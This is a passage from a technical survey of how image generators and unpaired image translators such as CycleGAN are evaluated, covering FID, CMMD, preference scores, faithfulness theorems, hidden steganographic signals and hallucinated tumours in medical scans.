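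To compare CMMD with human judgement, Jayasumana and colleagues made a worse version of the text-to-image model Muse by stopping its refinement early. Raters compared pictures from both versions for 1,633 prompts, and preferred the full version 92.5 per cent of the time and the early-stopped version 6.9 per cent. CMMD was also better for the full version, but FID was better for the early-stopped one (18.4 against 21.4). FID clearly failed here, but a single comparison doesn't show how often CMMD would agree with people across many models.

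Researchers have since added these measures without giving up FID. *M3-Score* (2026) reports that FID is still the most common measure for generated medical images, and proposes scoring fidelity, memorisation and coverage separately. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) repeats its main comparison with both DINOv2 and CMMD, because scores based on Inception's features can differ from human judgments. It also points out that one of the generators it tests works in a space built on DINOv2's features, so CMMD is the more independent measure for that generator. A network becomes less useful for evaluating generators once developers build it into them, as had already happened with GANs that trained on ImageNet features and scored too well on FID.

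### Scores based on prompts and preferences

When a picture comes from a prompt, an automatic measure can check membership more directly. CLIP Score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the prompt. If the prompt is "a horse", the score replaces an observer's judgement of whether the picture shows a horse, so it is subject to all of CLIP's errors. It needs no real photographs for comparison, so it doesn't penalise a picture of a saddled horse when the dataset contains none.

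Other scores come from networks trained to predict which of two pictures people prefer. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) reports one of these, ImageReward, alongside FID, CMMD and CLIP Score, and states that ImageReward matches human rankings better than FID or CLIP Score. In 2023, Yuval Kirstain and colleagues trained a similar network, PickScore, on choices that web app users made between pictures generated from their own prompts. On new pairs, PickScore predicted the user's choice 70.5 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for human experts. HPSv3, from 2025, learned from more than a million comparisons.

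PickScore's result suggests that it predicts what someone will like about as well as another person does. But liking a picture is different from judging that it belongs to the concept. People may prefer a dramatic picture of a horse at sunset to a dull but correct one, even if the dramatic one has a fifth leg that they don't notice.

A vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text and answers in words, can address membership itself. In 2024, Zhiqiu Lin and colleagues proposed VQAScore, which uses the probability that such a model answers "yes" when asked whether a picture x shows what the prompt describes:

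$$\text{score}(x) = P\big(\text{“yes”} \mid x,\ \text{“Does this picture show a horse?”}\big)$$

This replaces the whole of the observer's membership judgement, and a designer can change the question to ask about saddles or legs.

How closely a model's ratings agree with people's depends on the task. Max Ku and colleagues had GPT-4o rate generated pictures in a system called VIEScore. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of about 0.4 with people's ratings, close to the correlation of about 0.45 between different people's ratings. But people's agreement with one another was low on these tasks, so the result doesn't establish that either the model or the people were right.

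The five-legged horse is a harder test. In 2025, An Vo and colleagues gave several leading vision-language models altered pictures of familiar things, including animals with an extra leg, and asked them to count. The models answered correctly only about 17 per cent of the time, and most of their wrong answers gave the usual number. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do much better. But designers should still look for this kind of error, because a judge that reports the usual four legs will approve pictures that a careful observer would question.

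Public rankings return the judgement to people. On sites such as LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees pictures from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. The site turns these choices into ratings, much as chess organisations do with games. On the usual scale, if models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected probability that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

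so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64 per cent of the time. These rankings use far more people and more varied prompts than a laboratory test, and developers cannot choose which outputs to show. But the visitors are not a random sample of users, and a rating says nothing about how often a model's pictures fail. If both horses in a comparison have five legs, one of them can still win.

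## When a transformation between two concepts is faithful

FID, realism tests and public rankings judge pictures singly or as a collection. A system that turns horse pictures into zebra pictures has a further task, because each output also has to match its input. If a function G does this job, a designer can ask three things of it:

1. The output belongs to the target. G(x) is a zebra picture for every horse picture x.
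2. Another function can undo the map. Some function F recovers x from G(x).
3. The output keeps what it should of the input, such as the animal's pose, its position and the background. If k(x) stands for these properties of a picture x, then k(G(x)) = k(x).

G is *faithful* if it meets the first and third requirements. CycleGAN trains G to meet the first two because doing so may lead it to meet the third as well.

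Meeting one requirement doesn't guarantee the next. A function that turns every horse into the same flawless zebra meets the first, but nobody can tell from the zebra which horse went in. A function that pairs horses with zebras in a shuffled order meets the first two and fails the third. A faithful function may also be impossible to undo, as when it turns a brown horse and a black horse into the same zebra.

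### Shuffled pairs

Suppose there are only three horse pictures, with the horse on the left, in the middle or on the right, and three zebra pictures with the same positions. G can match them one to one in 3! = 6 ways:

| Left horse becomes | Middle horse becomes | Right horse becomes | Positions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left zebra | Middle zebra | Right zebra | 3 |
| Left zebra | Right zebra | Middle zebra | 1 |
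| Middle zebra | Left zebra | Right zebra | 1 |
| Right zebra | Middle zebra | Left zebra | 1 |
| Middle zebra | Right zebra | Left zebra | 0 |
| Right zebra | Left zebra | Middle zebra | 0 |

Each matching uses every zebra once, so the outputs have exactly the right distribution. F can reverse each matching, so the cycle error is zero. With 939 pictures on each side, there would be 939! matchings, or about 10^2,385, and all of them would meet both standards perfectly. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (De Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari, 2019) makes the same point about any two finite sets, and adds that a system could turn beach photographs into mountain paintings and mountain photographs into beach paintings while still meeting both standards.

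A wrong map can follow a simple rule, unlike a random shuffle, which might be hard for a network to learn. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, consider a system that turns handbags into shoes of a similar style. It could turn every striped bag into a checkerboard shoe and every checkerboard bag into a striped shoe, then undo the swap when turning the shoes back into bags.

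Continuous quantities allow this too. Suppose a horse's position x, as a percentage of the picture's width, follows a normal distribution with mean μ = 50. The function

$$x \mapsto 2\mu - x$$

sends a horse at 30 to 70 and a horse at 55 to 45. It moves every horse except one exactly in the centre. But a normal distribution is equally dense at equal distances on either side of its mean, so the distribution of positions stays the same. If G reflects each position in this way, its zebras have the right distribution, and F can reflect them back.

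An invertible rearrangement that leaves a distribution unchanged, like this reflection, is a *measure-preserving automorphism*.

### All the perfect solutions

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space*, proved that these rearrangements account for all of CycleGAN's ambiguity. They studied an idealised version of its loss, which is zero only if both generators' outputs have exactly the right distributions and both round trips return the original picture. (All the equalities below may fail on a set of pictures with probability zero.)

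Suppose the pair (G, F) has zero loss, and φ is a measure-preserving automorphism of the horse pictures. Then the pair (G∘φ, φ⁻¹∘F) also has zero loss, where G∘φ means "first φ, then G". The proof checks each part of the loss:

- *Distributions.* φ rearranges the horse pictures without changing their distribution, so G receives the same mix as before and its outputs still match the zebras. F's outputs match the horses, and φ⁻¹ leaves that distribution unchanged as well.
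- *Round trip from a horse x.* Since F undoes G, φ⁻¹(F(G(φ(x)))) = φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x.
- *Round trip from a zebra y.* Since φ undoes φ⁻¹, G(φ(φ⁻¹(F(y)))) = G(F(y)) = y.

The new map differs from G unless φ is the identity. If G(φ(x)) = G(x) for every x, then applying F to both sides gives φ(x) = x.

Conversely, every other solution arises in this way. Let (G′, F′) be any second pair with zero loss, and define φ as F∘G′. This function turns horses into zebras by the second system and back into horses by the first, so it rearranges the horse pictures and preserves their distribution. Then

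$$G\circ\varphi = G\circ F\circ G' = G' \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varphi^{-1}\circ F = F'\circ G\circ F = F'$$

If a perfect solution exists, the number of perfect solutions equals the number of measure-preserving automorphisms, which is six for three equally likely horses.

Moriakov and colleagues describe a large family of such rearrangements that are smooth, which suggests that a network could learn them. If an invertible generator turns lists of normally distributed random numbers into pictures, one can rearrange the pictures by converting each back into its list, rotating the list as a point in space, and running the generator again. Rotation doesn't change a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, so the distribution of pictures stays the same. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, proved that a continuous rearrangement exists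 under mild conditions, mainly that the distribution has a continuous density that is positive throughout a region without holes.

### Digits and brain scans

To test whether CycleGAN learns such rearrangements in practice, Moriakov and colleagues trained it to translate MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, into itself. The natural solution was to return each picture unchanged. Instead, the network learned to permute the digits, for example by swapping 2s and 6s, as they found by using a separate classifier to identify the digits in the outputs. The outputs still looked like ordinary digits, so someone who saw only them would not have noticed the change.

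Moriakov and colleagues used a generator that passed each picture through a narrow layer, with no skip connections around it. Skip connections make it easier for a network to return something close to its input, so this experiment shows what the loss permits rather than how often a typical CycleGAN goes wrong. They suspect that architecture has a major influence.

Their second experiment used brain scans from the BRATS2015 collection and a network that did have these connections. The task was to turn one type of MRI scan, T1, into another, FLAIR, and back. This task has a correct answer, because the same patient can have both scans. The researchers trained CycleGAN without pairs, then flipped its outputs left to right, which would move a tumour to the other side of the brain. The loss rose only from 0.83 to 1.01. For T1 to FLAIR, however, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how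 closely the pixels match the correct scan, fell from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels, equivalent to about a sevenfold increase in mean squared error. Moriakov and colleagues advise against using CycleGAN for critical tasks such as medical imaging when the two kinds of picture differ substantially.

Replacing the GAN with a flow-matching model doesn't solve the problem. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (Shrestha and Fu, 2025) shows flow-matching models turning photographs of people into cartoons of unrelated people. These models also learn to match distributions, so they can learn the same rearrangements.

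### Preferring small changes and simple networks

The oldest remedy adds an *identity loss*, a penalty for changing the picture. In the form that Moriakov and colleagues analyse, it is

$$\alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\|G(x)-x\| + \mathbb{E}_{y}\|F(y)-y\|\big)$$

where α sets its weight. On the brain scans, a weight of 10 made flipping much more costly, raising the loss from 0.46 to 2.31. But the quality of the unflipped outputs improved only from 23.8 to 24.6 decibels, and higher weights did no better.

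The identity loss assumes that the correct output is close to the input, pixel by pixel. It does little against rearrangements that move each picture only slightly. If φ⁻¹ never increases the distance between two pictures, Moriakov and colleagues proved that switching to the rearranged solution adds at most

$$2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\|\varphi(x)-x\|$$

to the total loss. Suppose the correct G and F each change a picture by 0.30 on average, and φ changes it by 0.02. The correct solution then has an identity loss of 0.60α, and the wrong one costs at most 0.04α more. When the two concepts look very different, designers also have to keep α small, or the penalty will discourage the stripes themselves.

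Galanti and colleagues suggested that unpaired translation succeeds because researchers choose networks just large enough for the job. They measure a function's complexity by the number of layers in the shallowest network that computes it, and conjecture that the simplest function with the right output distribution is close to the intended one. A function that shuffled the pictures before translating them could have the same output distribution, but it would need extra layers. A small enough network should therefore find the right alignment even without cycle consistency, while one with too many layers may find a wrong one. They report experiments that support both predictions.

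Requiring simplicity can still leave more than one possible function, as their toy example shows. The task is to map one line segment onto a parallel one, and infinitely many functions do this while preserving the even spread of points. A network with a single hidden layer of two units can represent only two of them, which are equally simple. One keeps each point's position along the segment, and the other is the familiar reflection, which reverses the segment end to end.

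*Generalization Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with WGANs* (Galanti, Benaim and Wolf, 2018) bounds a learned map's error by two terms. The first is how poorly the algorithm's outputs fit the target distribution, and the second is how far the map is from the most distant alternative that the same algorithm could have learned. A designer can estimate the second term, which measures the remaining ambiguity, by training two networks that both fit the data but disagree as much as possible. *Risk Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with IPMs* (Galanti, Benaim and Wolf, 2021) develops the bound for a wider family of adversarial methods. Large disagreement between the networks is a useful warning, but close agreement is weaker evidence that the map is faithful, because both networks may be biased toward the same unintended map.

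De Bézenac and colleagues replace simplicity with an explicit rule. The designer chooses a cost c(x, y) for turning x into y, and the system looks for the cheapest function T that produces the right distribution:

$$\min_{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[c(x, T(x))\big] \quad\text{such that the push-forward of the horses through } T \text{ matches the zebras}$$

This is the problem of *optimal transport*, which originally concerned moving a heap of earth with the least effort. In the example with three horses, number the positions 1, 2 and 3 and measure effort by the squared distance moved. Keeping every position takes a total effort of 0. Exchanging two neighbours takes 1 + 1 = 2, and exchanging left and right takes 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. The other two matchings take 6 each, so minimising total effort gives the faithful matching. An established theorem guarantees a unique map of least total effort for continuous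 distributions if the effort of moving x to y is a strictly convex function of x − y, as squared distance is.

CycleGAN may already follow a rule like this without being explicitly given one. On a toy problem, De Bézenac and colleagues found that it recovered the right pairs when its parameters started close to zero, so that the untrained network barely changed its input. It failed to recover them when the parameters started much larger.

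The lowest-cost map is the right one only if the cost reflects what the designer wants to keep. De Bézenac and colleagues showed this with two sets of pictures of handwritten 0s and 1s. The first set has 0s on the left and 1s on the right, and the second has them the other way round. A designer might want to change the digit and keep its position, or keep the digit and move it, and both tasks use the same two datasets. CycleGAN consistently changed the digit, scoring 99.9 per cent on the first task and 0 on the second. Optimal transport with ordinary squared distance did the same. To solve the second task, the researchers trained a classifier to find which internal features indicated position, then assigned no cost to changes in those features. The system then produced the correct digit in the correct position 83.4 per cent of the time.

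This example rules out any general solution based on unpaired data alone. A fixed rule that uses only the two datasets must give the same answer for both tasks, so it fails at least one of them. Simplicity and least change are such rules unless someone adjusts them to the task.

### Labels for what should stay the same

Labels can supply the missing information. Shrestha and Fu divide both datasets by a trait that the translation should preserve, then train one map to match every group to its counterpart. Suppose the positions of adult horses have a mean of 40 and those of foals a mean of 60, with the same spread. Reflection about 40 preserves the distribution for adults but sends a typical foal from 60 to 20. Reflection about 60 fails for the adults. Requiring one map to match both groups therefore rules out both reflections.

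The general condition is that, for any two separate regions of the space of pictures, each open and in one piece, pictures from at least one group are more likely to fall in one than in the other. Shrestha and Fu proved that if this condition holds and a correct one-to-one map exists, only the correct map matches all the groups. If the condition fails only for small regions, the map's error is correspondingly small.

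More groups should help. If any two groups fail the condition with probability at most ρ, the theorem gives a success probability of at least 1 − ρ^m for m pairs of groups. With ρ = 0.5, this lower bound is 50 per cent for two groups and 98 per cent for four groups, which form six pairs. The calculation treats the pairs' failures as independent, which may be too optimistic. If adults, foals, brown horses and black horses all appear equally often in mirror-image poses, flipping every picture preserves all four groups. All six pairs then fail together, and more labels of this kind won't help.

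The tests were nevertheless encouraging. Shrestha and Fu made translation harder by rotating the target pictures by 90 degrees, then compared each output with the known correct answer using LPIPS, a network-based measure of visual difference on which lower is better. On drawings and rotated photographs of shoes, their method used four labels, such as "boot" and "sandal", and scored 0.29. CycleGAN scored 0.43, or 0.65 with an identity loss, which suits a rotation task poorly. On handwritten digits, their method scored 0.11, while CycleGAN scored 0.34, or 0.27 with the identity loss. The digit result is less surprising because the labels identified the digit, which CycleGAN had been getting wrong.

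Someone has to choose which traits the translation should preserve, and every training picture needs a label. CLIP can supply the labels, as it did in a task that turned photographs of celebrities into cartoons, but a person still had to choose to preserve hair colour and gender.

### One correct pair

An *anchor pair* is an input and its correct output, supplied by someone who knows the intended transformation. In the three-horse example, one anchor pair reduces the six possible matchings to two, and a second pair is needed to decide between those. With 939 pictures on each side, 938! matchings remain after the first pair.

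Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, proved that one pair is enough to identify the correct map if that map also has a sparse structure. If each picture is a list of D numbers, the map's *Jacobian* is a D by D table of how strongly each output number responds to a small change in each input number. Sparse here means that many entries are zero, in a pattern where each input number has some set of output numbers that all depend on it and have no other input in common. Among the invertible maps that match the target distribution and get the anchor pair right, the method looks for the one whose Jacobian has the fewest non-zero entries.

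The proof narrows down the possible errors in three steps, with some technical conditions to exclude degenerate cases:

1. *Sparsity.* An existing theorem about separating mixed signals implies that the learned map can differ from the correct one in only two ways. It may shuffle the D input numbers among themselves, and it may transform each number separately. It cannot blend them.
2. *Matching distributions.* Each of these separate transformations must turn the distribution of one number into that of another. In one dimension, only two smooth functions can do this, one that keeps the order of the values and one that reverses it. At most D! × 2^D candidates therefore remain.
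3. *The anchor.* A wrong candidate gets the anchor right only if its rearrangement happens to leave the anchor's input unchanged. Each wrong candidate does this for a set of inputs with probability zero. There are finitely many candidates, so a randomly drawn anchor eliminates all the wrong ones with probability one.

Suppose each picture is just two numbers, and the pictures are spread evenly over a square with sides from 0 to 1. The formula gives 2! × 2² = 8 candidates, which are the ways of rotating or reflecting the square, including leaving it alone. If the anchor's input is (0.2, 0.7), the other seven move it to places such as (0.8, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.2), so a single pair rules out all seven. An anchor at (0.5, 0.7) would not rule out the left-right reflection, because that reflection leaves the point where it is. A random draw almost never lands exactly there, but a person who picks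 a centred picture might come close.

In an experiment that rotated handwritten digits, the method needed both sparsity and an anchor to reduce error. The average error was 0.50 with distribution matching alone, 0.63 with sparsity added, 0.65 with one anchor added, and 0.20 with both. Five shorter training runs with different random anchors gave an average error of 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the choice of anchor affected the error somewhat but not drastically.

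The shoe pictures needed more pairs. With one pair, the LPIPS score was 0.40, about the same as the 0.39 of StarGAN-v2, an existing method that uses no pairs. The score fell to 0.39 with two pairs, 0.38 with five and 0.32 with ten, which is close to the score of the method that labels every picture. Shrestha and colleagues say that up to ten pairs usually give sensible results on pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. They attribute the gap between theory and practice to maps that are only approximately sparse and to training that doesn't find the best solution. The theorem also assumes exact anchors and unlimited unpaired data.

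Sparsity is plausible for rotating a picture or removing noise, where each output pixel depends on a few input pixels. It is less obviously right for zebras, because the direction of a stripe may depend on the shape of the whole animal.

Even where sparsity holds, it can't replace the pair. Flipping a picture only reorders its pixels, so the correct map and its mirror image have equally sparse Jacobians. If the flip also preserves the distribution, you can't tell the two maps apart from unpaired pictures, however many you have. A person can settle which is correct by matching one asymmetric horse to its correct zebra.

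### When there is no single correct zebra

These theorems assume that every input has one correct output. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that this is doubtful for horses and zebras. Shrestha and Fu list this assumption as a limitation of their theory. Galanti and colleagues extend their error bound to tasks with several acceptable maps, where the aim is to get close to any one of them.

The definition of faithfulness by kept properties doesn't need a unique answer. Any G that produces zebras and satisfies k(G(x)) = k(x) is faithful, and many different functions can qualify. It also separates harmless rearrangements from harmful ones. If G is faithful, then for any rearrangement φ,

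$$k\big(G(\varphi(x))\big) = k(\varphi(x))$$

G∘φ is faithful exactly when φ preserves the chosen properties of every picture. It stays faithful under a rearrangement that exchanges two horses differing only in coat colour if colour isn't a chosen property, but not under one that exchanges a grazing horse with a galloping one if posture is. Moriakov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about systems that use a network to extract a picture's style and preserve it. They expect the remaining ambiguity to consist of the rearrangements that this network cannot detect.

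This also fixes Gavranović's requirement that an observer recognise *the* concept's map from horses to zebras. The observer can instead compare the pose, position and background of a horse and its zebra, without having a particular set of stripes in mind.

The approved zebra in an anchor pair is one acceptable answer among many, so training the network to reproduce it exactly would also penalise equally good stripes. One pair also doesn't determine which properties matter. If the pose and the meadow both stay the same, the pair doesn't show whether the meadow had to. The designer can find out by showing the observer a zebra in the same pose on a savannah. Some people will accept it, since zebras live there, and others will insist on the original meadow. They have different transformations in mind, and a generator can be faithful to one and not the other.

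Brain scans have the opposite problem. Each T1 scan has a correct FLAIR counterpart, at least for a given patient and moment, but a person may not be able to tell from the input and output whether the model produced it. A radiologist comparing the two images would notice if the brain had been flipped, but would need the patient's real FLAIR scan to check whether a small lesion has the right brightness.

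## How CycleGAN and later translation models are tested

There is no correct zebra picture to compare with a translated photograph of a horse, so Zhu and colleagues measured CycleGAN mainly on tasks that have correct answers. They used aerial photographs paired with maps of the same places, and street photographs paired with *label maps*, in which each pixel's colour shows whether it belongs to a car, a road, a building or something else. They trained CycleGAN without the pairings and used them only for testing. For horses and zebras, they published pictures chosen as "relatively successful results", but no numerical test.

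### Fooling people with maps

In the Mechanical Turk study, 25 participants per method saw pairs of images, one real and one generated, and clicked on the one they thought was real. Each participant completed 10 practice trials with feedback, then 40 scored trials. A perfect imitation would fool people half the time. CycleGAN's aerial photographs fooled them on 26.8 per cent of trials and its maps on 23.2 per cent, while none of the four other unpaired methods exceeded 2.6 per cent.

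The protocol came from *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), which introduced pix2pix, a system that learns from matched pairs. For maps and aerial photographs, the real and generated pictures in a trial came from different inputs, to make the task harder and avoid scores close to zero. Presumably, people who saw two versions of the same place could spot a misplaced road by comparing them. Participants didn't see the input map either, so a flawless aerial photograph of the wrong town would have fooled them. Like HYPE, this test measures realism but not faithfulness.

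A second comparison, with larger images, supports this reading. CycleGAN's aerial photographs fooled people on 37.5 per cent of trials and pix2pix's on 33.9 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. But pix2pix, which was trained on the correct answers, did much better than CycleGAN when Zhu and colleagues checked outputs against inputs.

### Reading the picture back

For that check they used the *FCN score*, also from Isola and colleagues. It works as follows:

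1. The generator turns a label map into a street photograph.
2. FCN, a segmentation network trained on real street photographs, labels every pixel of the generated one.
3. A program compares FCN's labels with the original label map.

Per-pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the two maps agree. Per-class accuracy averages the accuracies of the individual classes, so the traffic sign class counts as much as the road class. Class IoU, or intersection over union, divides the area that both maps assign to a class by the area that at least one map assigns to it, then averages the result over the classes.

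| Training method | Per-pixel accuracy | Per-class accuracy | Class IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| pix2pix, trained on pairs | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| CycleGAN | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Adversarial loss alone | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Cycle-consistency loss alone | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

FCN makes mistakes too. In the experiments of Isola and colleagues, its per-pixel accuracy on real photographs was only 0.80, so even a perfect generator could not be expected to score 1.

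The FCN score comes closer to measuring faithfulness than the Mechanical Turk study because it compares each output with its own input. If k(x) is the layout of roads, cars and buildings in x, the score estimates how much of k(x) survives in G(x). A generator that assigned its street scenes to the wrong inputs would lose points wherever the layouts differed. The score misses faults in anything the label map leaves out, such as the position of a car's wheels, unless they are bad enough to confuse FCN.

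The third row of the table shows that removing the cycle-consistency loss lowered per-pixel accuracy by just 0.01, although this loss is supposed to tie an output to its input. Perhaps the network tends to preserve the layout even without this loss, as theories based on simplicity or small changes would predict. But street scenes also resemble one another, with road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so a generator can get many pixels right without using its input.

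Zhu and colleagues' results for the opposite task, turning photographs into label maps, show how large this effect can be. With the adversarial loss alone, the network produced the same label map for every photograph, yet it still labelled 53 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 58 per cent for the full CycleGAN. Class IoU distinguished the two much better, at 0.07 and 0.16 respectively. A per-pixel accuracy near 50 per cent is therefore very weak evidence of faithfulness on these scenes.

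Despite this weakness, the FCN score can still reveal a collapse of this kind. Isola and colleagues trained a generator with a discriminator that was not given the input. The generator also produced nearly the same picture every time, but its per-pixel FCN score was only 0.22.

### Failures and later tests on horses

Zhu and colleagues reported that when they trained CycleGAN to turn dogs into cats, it learned to make only minimal changes. Such outputs keep the pose and background but don't show cats. CycleGAN did well on tasks that required new colours and textures but had little success on tasks that required new shapes.

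CycleGAN also failed on a photograph of a man riding a horse, which the researchers attributed to the lack of riders in the training pictures. In other tasks, it sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings, and it often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets. The adversarial and cycle-consistency losses permit both of these wrong pairings.

*Generative Semantic Manipulation with Contrasting GAN* (Liang, Zhang and Xing, 2017) gave an early numerical result for horses and zebras. The researchers collected 10 judgements on each of 100 pictures per method for each task. People took 9.6 per cent of CycleGAN's pictures for real, and 10.9 per cent of those from the researchers' own system. If there were 2,000 independent judgements per method, the 1.3-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points either way, so it could be due to chance.

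*Attention-GAN for Object Transfiguration in Wild Images* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2018) found a larger difference. Attention-GAN uses one network to locate the animal and another to change it, and copies the rest of the picture from the original. For each of 100 test images, 10 participants compared the outputs of Attention-GAN and CycleGAN and chose the more realistic one. A majority preferred Attention-GAN on 92 images and CycleGAN on one, and the other seven were ties.

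Both outputs in a pair came from the same source image, which makes the comparison fairer than one between unrelated pictures. But people can judge which output is "more realistic" without looking at the source. CycleGAN often put stripes on the background, and in some pictures on a man's face, so people may have rejected its outputs for looking odd without considering the original. For apples and oranges, which mostly appear in close-up against simple backgrounds, people preferred Attention-GAN's output on only 60 images.

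Chen and colleagues measured background preservation separately. They removed each animal using outlines from an existing dataset, then compared the backgrounds before and after translation. For horse to zebra, the peak signal-to-noise ratio was 18.2 decibels for CycleGAN and 22.3 for Attention-GAN, so CycleGAN's mean squared error was about two and a half times as large. On SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical pictures, CycleGAN scored 0.67 and Attention-GAN 0.90.

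A preservation score also has to be paired with a measure of the translation itself, because a system that returned every horse unchanged would get a perfect preservation score. Chen and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when they put more weight on keeping the selected region small. The background score rose to 24.2 decibels, but the region no longer covered the whole horse and the zebras got worse.

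### Details hidden in the output

Cycle consistency seems to test preservation without needing correct answers or outlines. If F can recover the original from G(x), G(x) must contain the information needed to reconstruct it. Zhu and colleagues reported that the recovered images were often close to the originals, even for aerial photographs turned into maps and back.

A correct map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of each tree, so G had to be storing such details invisibly, like the horse's coat colour in the zebra picture. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) investigated how CycleGAN recovered such details. In one example, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became a plain grey area on the map, but every dot reappeared in the recovered photograph.

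They ran several tests on the maps:

- *More contrast.* When they amplified small local differences in brightness, areas of the generated map that had looked plain turned out to contain a fine texture. A real map did not have this extra texture.
- *Noise.* They added random noise to the map before F turned it back into a photograph. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 levels out of 256 changed the photograph almost as much as any stronger noise did.
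- *Compression.* Saving the map as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail, was enough to ruin the recovered photograph.
- *Added trees.* They edited a tree into a field at one place, then at another, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, F produced a photograph with both trees.

For the noise test, let G turn photographs into maps, F turn maps into photographs, and z be the noise. The measure is

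$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\,\|F(G(x)+z) - F(G(x))\|_1\,\big]$$

Smooth noise, which changes neighbouring pixels together, had little effect on V. F therefore relied mostly on fine, faint patterns, and much less on the roads and parks that a person would see.

Chu and colleagues could also make F produce almost any aerial photograph they chose by adding a faint pattern to an unrelated map, without visibly changing the map. The cycle error can therefore be low even if the map shows the wrong place, as long as the hidden pattern makes F reproduce the original photograph.

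F is a poor test of G's output because the two are trained together, so F can learn to decode patterns hidden in that output. FCN is better suited to evaluate it because it was trained on real photographs and never with the generator. Human observers are also a better test, since they can't read the hidden pattern and will judge only the visible map.

### Measuring the hidden signal

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, turned this discovery into a measurement. They translated frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V into label maps and back. A proper label map uses only a few colours, one for each class, so they replaced every pixel's colour with the nearest permitted one. This cleaning, written ⌊·⌋, should remove a faint signal and leave the visible labels nearly the same. Their *reconstruction honesty* is how much the recovery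 error grows after cleaning:

$$\text{RH} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\|F(\lfloor G(x_i)\rfloor)-x_i\| - \|F(G(x_i))-x_i\|\Big)$$

Despite the name, a lower number is better. If F uses only the visible labels, cleaning makes little difference and RH is near zero.

They also tried two changes to CycleGAN's training. One adds noise to the label map before F receives it, to destroy faint signals. The other adds a discriminator that receives an original and its recovered version in random order and is trained to tell which is which. The table gives sensitivity to noise as a total over a range of noise strengths, and lower is better.

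| System | Accuracy of label maps | RH | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.226 | 27.4 | 447 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 0.240 | 9.2 | 94 |
| CycleGAN with guessing discriminator | 0.237 | 11.4 | 213 |
| UNIT | 0.075 | 6.4 | 362 |
| MUNIT with cycle loss | 0.126 | 2.5 | 245 |

Both changes greatly reduced the hidden signal, and the label maps became slightly more accurate. But pix2pix, which uses paired training, reached 0.404, so the hidden signal explained only a small part of the errors in CycleGAN's maps. In one example, CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, and then recovered the car perfectly.

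UNIT and MUNIT, two other unpaired systems, had better RH than CycleGAN but much less accurate label maps. RH measures only the difference between two errors, so a system that recovers pictures equally badly with or without cleaning gets a good score. Bashkirova and colleagues could tell that the label maps were less accurate because they had the correct label map for each frame.

CycleGAN can also hide information in tasks that don't require removing any. The researchers translated pictures of one computer-generated actor into another performing the same action, where each picture has one correct counterpart. CycleGAN was again sensitive to faint noise. Training with noise reduced this sensitivity from 6.5 to 1.1 and the mean squared error against the correct pictures from 32.5 to 22.2.

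### Tumours that appear and disappear

A hidden signal does no harm if the user only wants a nice picture. In medicine, the visible content matters, and *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) showed that CycleGAN could add or remove a tumour when translating a scan.

Researchers translated brain MRI scans from FLAIR to T1. Half of the FLAIR training images showed a tumour. The researchers varied the share of T1 training images with tumours from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and trained a separate CycleGAN for each share. They did the same for two methods that learn from paired images, and tested all 33 models on 300 new images.

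More of CycleGAN's outputs appeared to show tumours when more of the T1 training images contained them. The model removed tumours from sick patients' scans when none of the T1 images contained tumours, and added them to healthy patients' scans when all of the T1 images did.

The adversarial loss requires this. Suppose 50 of every 100 input images show tumours, but 90 of every 100 target images do. To match the target distribution, G has to add a tumour to at least 40 of the 50 healthy images. The faithful map would keep all 50 healthy and incur a higher adversarial loss. This problem is worse than the ambiguity behind the shuffled pairs because the faithful map is no longer one of the perfect solutions. A better optimiser would therefore exacerbate it.

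The experiment was deliberately extreme, and a classifier with 80 per cent accuracy judged the images in place of a doctor. An unreliable classifier could misjudge many images, but it would be unlikely to produce such a steady trend across 11 models. Cohen and colleagues also had the true T1 images and found errors in the outputs even where the classifier was right. The method trained on paired images with only a pixel-by-pixel loss was the least affected. It failed mainly when the test images contained tumours but its training data did not.

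Matching the proportions of healthy and sick patients in the two datasets would remove this pressure. But designers can match only the properties they know about, and an unlabelled rare disease could still be more common in one dataset than the other.

### What experts can judge without the true image

Doctors have tested many later systems, often by judging whether an image looks real. A common application is *virtual staining*. Pathologists normally dye a thin slice of tissue to make its cells visible, and a virtual stain is a computed picture of what the dyed slice would look like.

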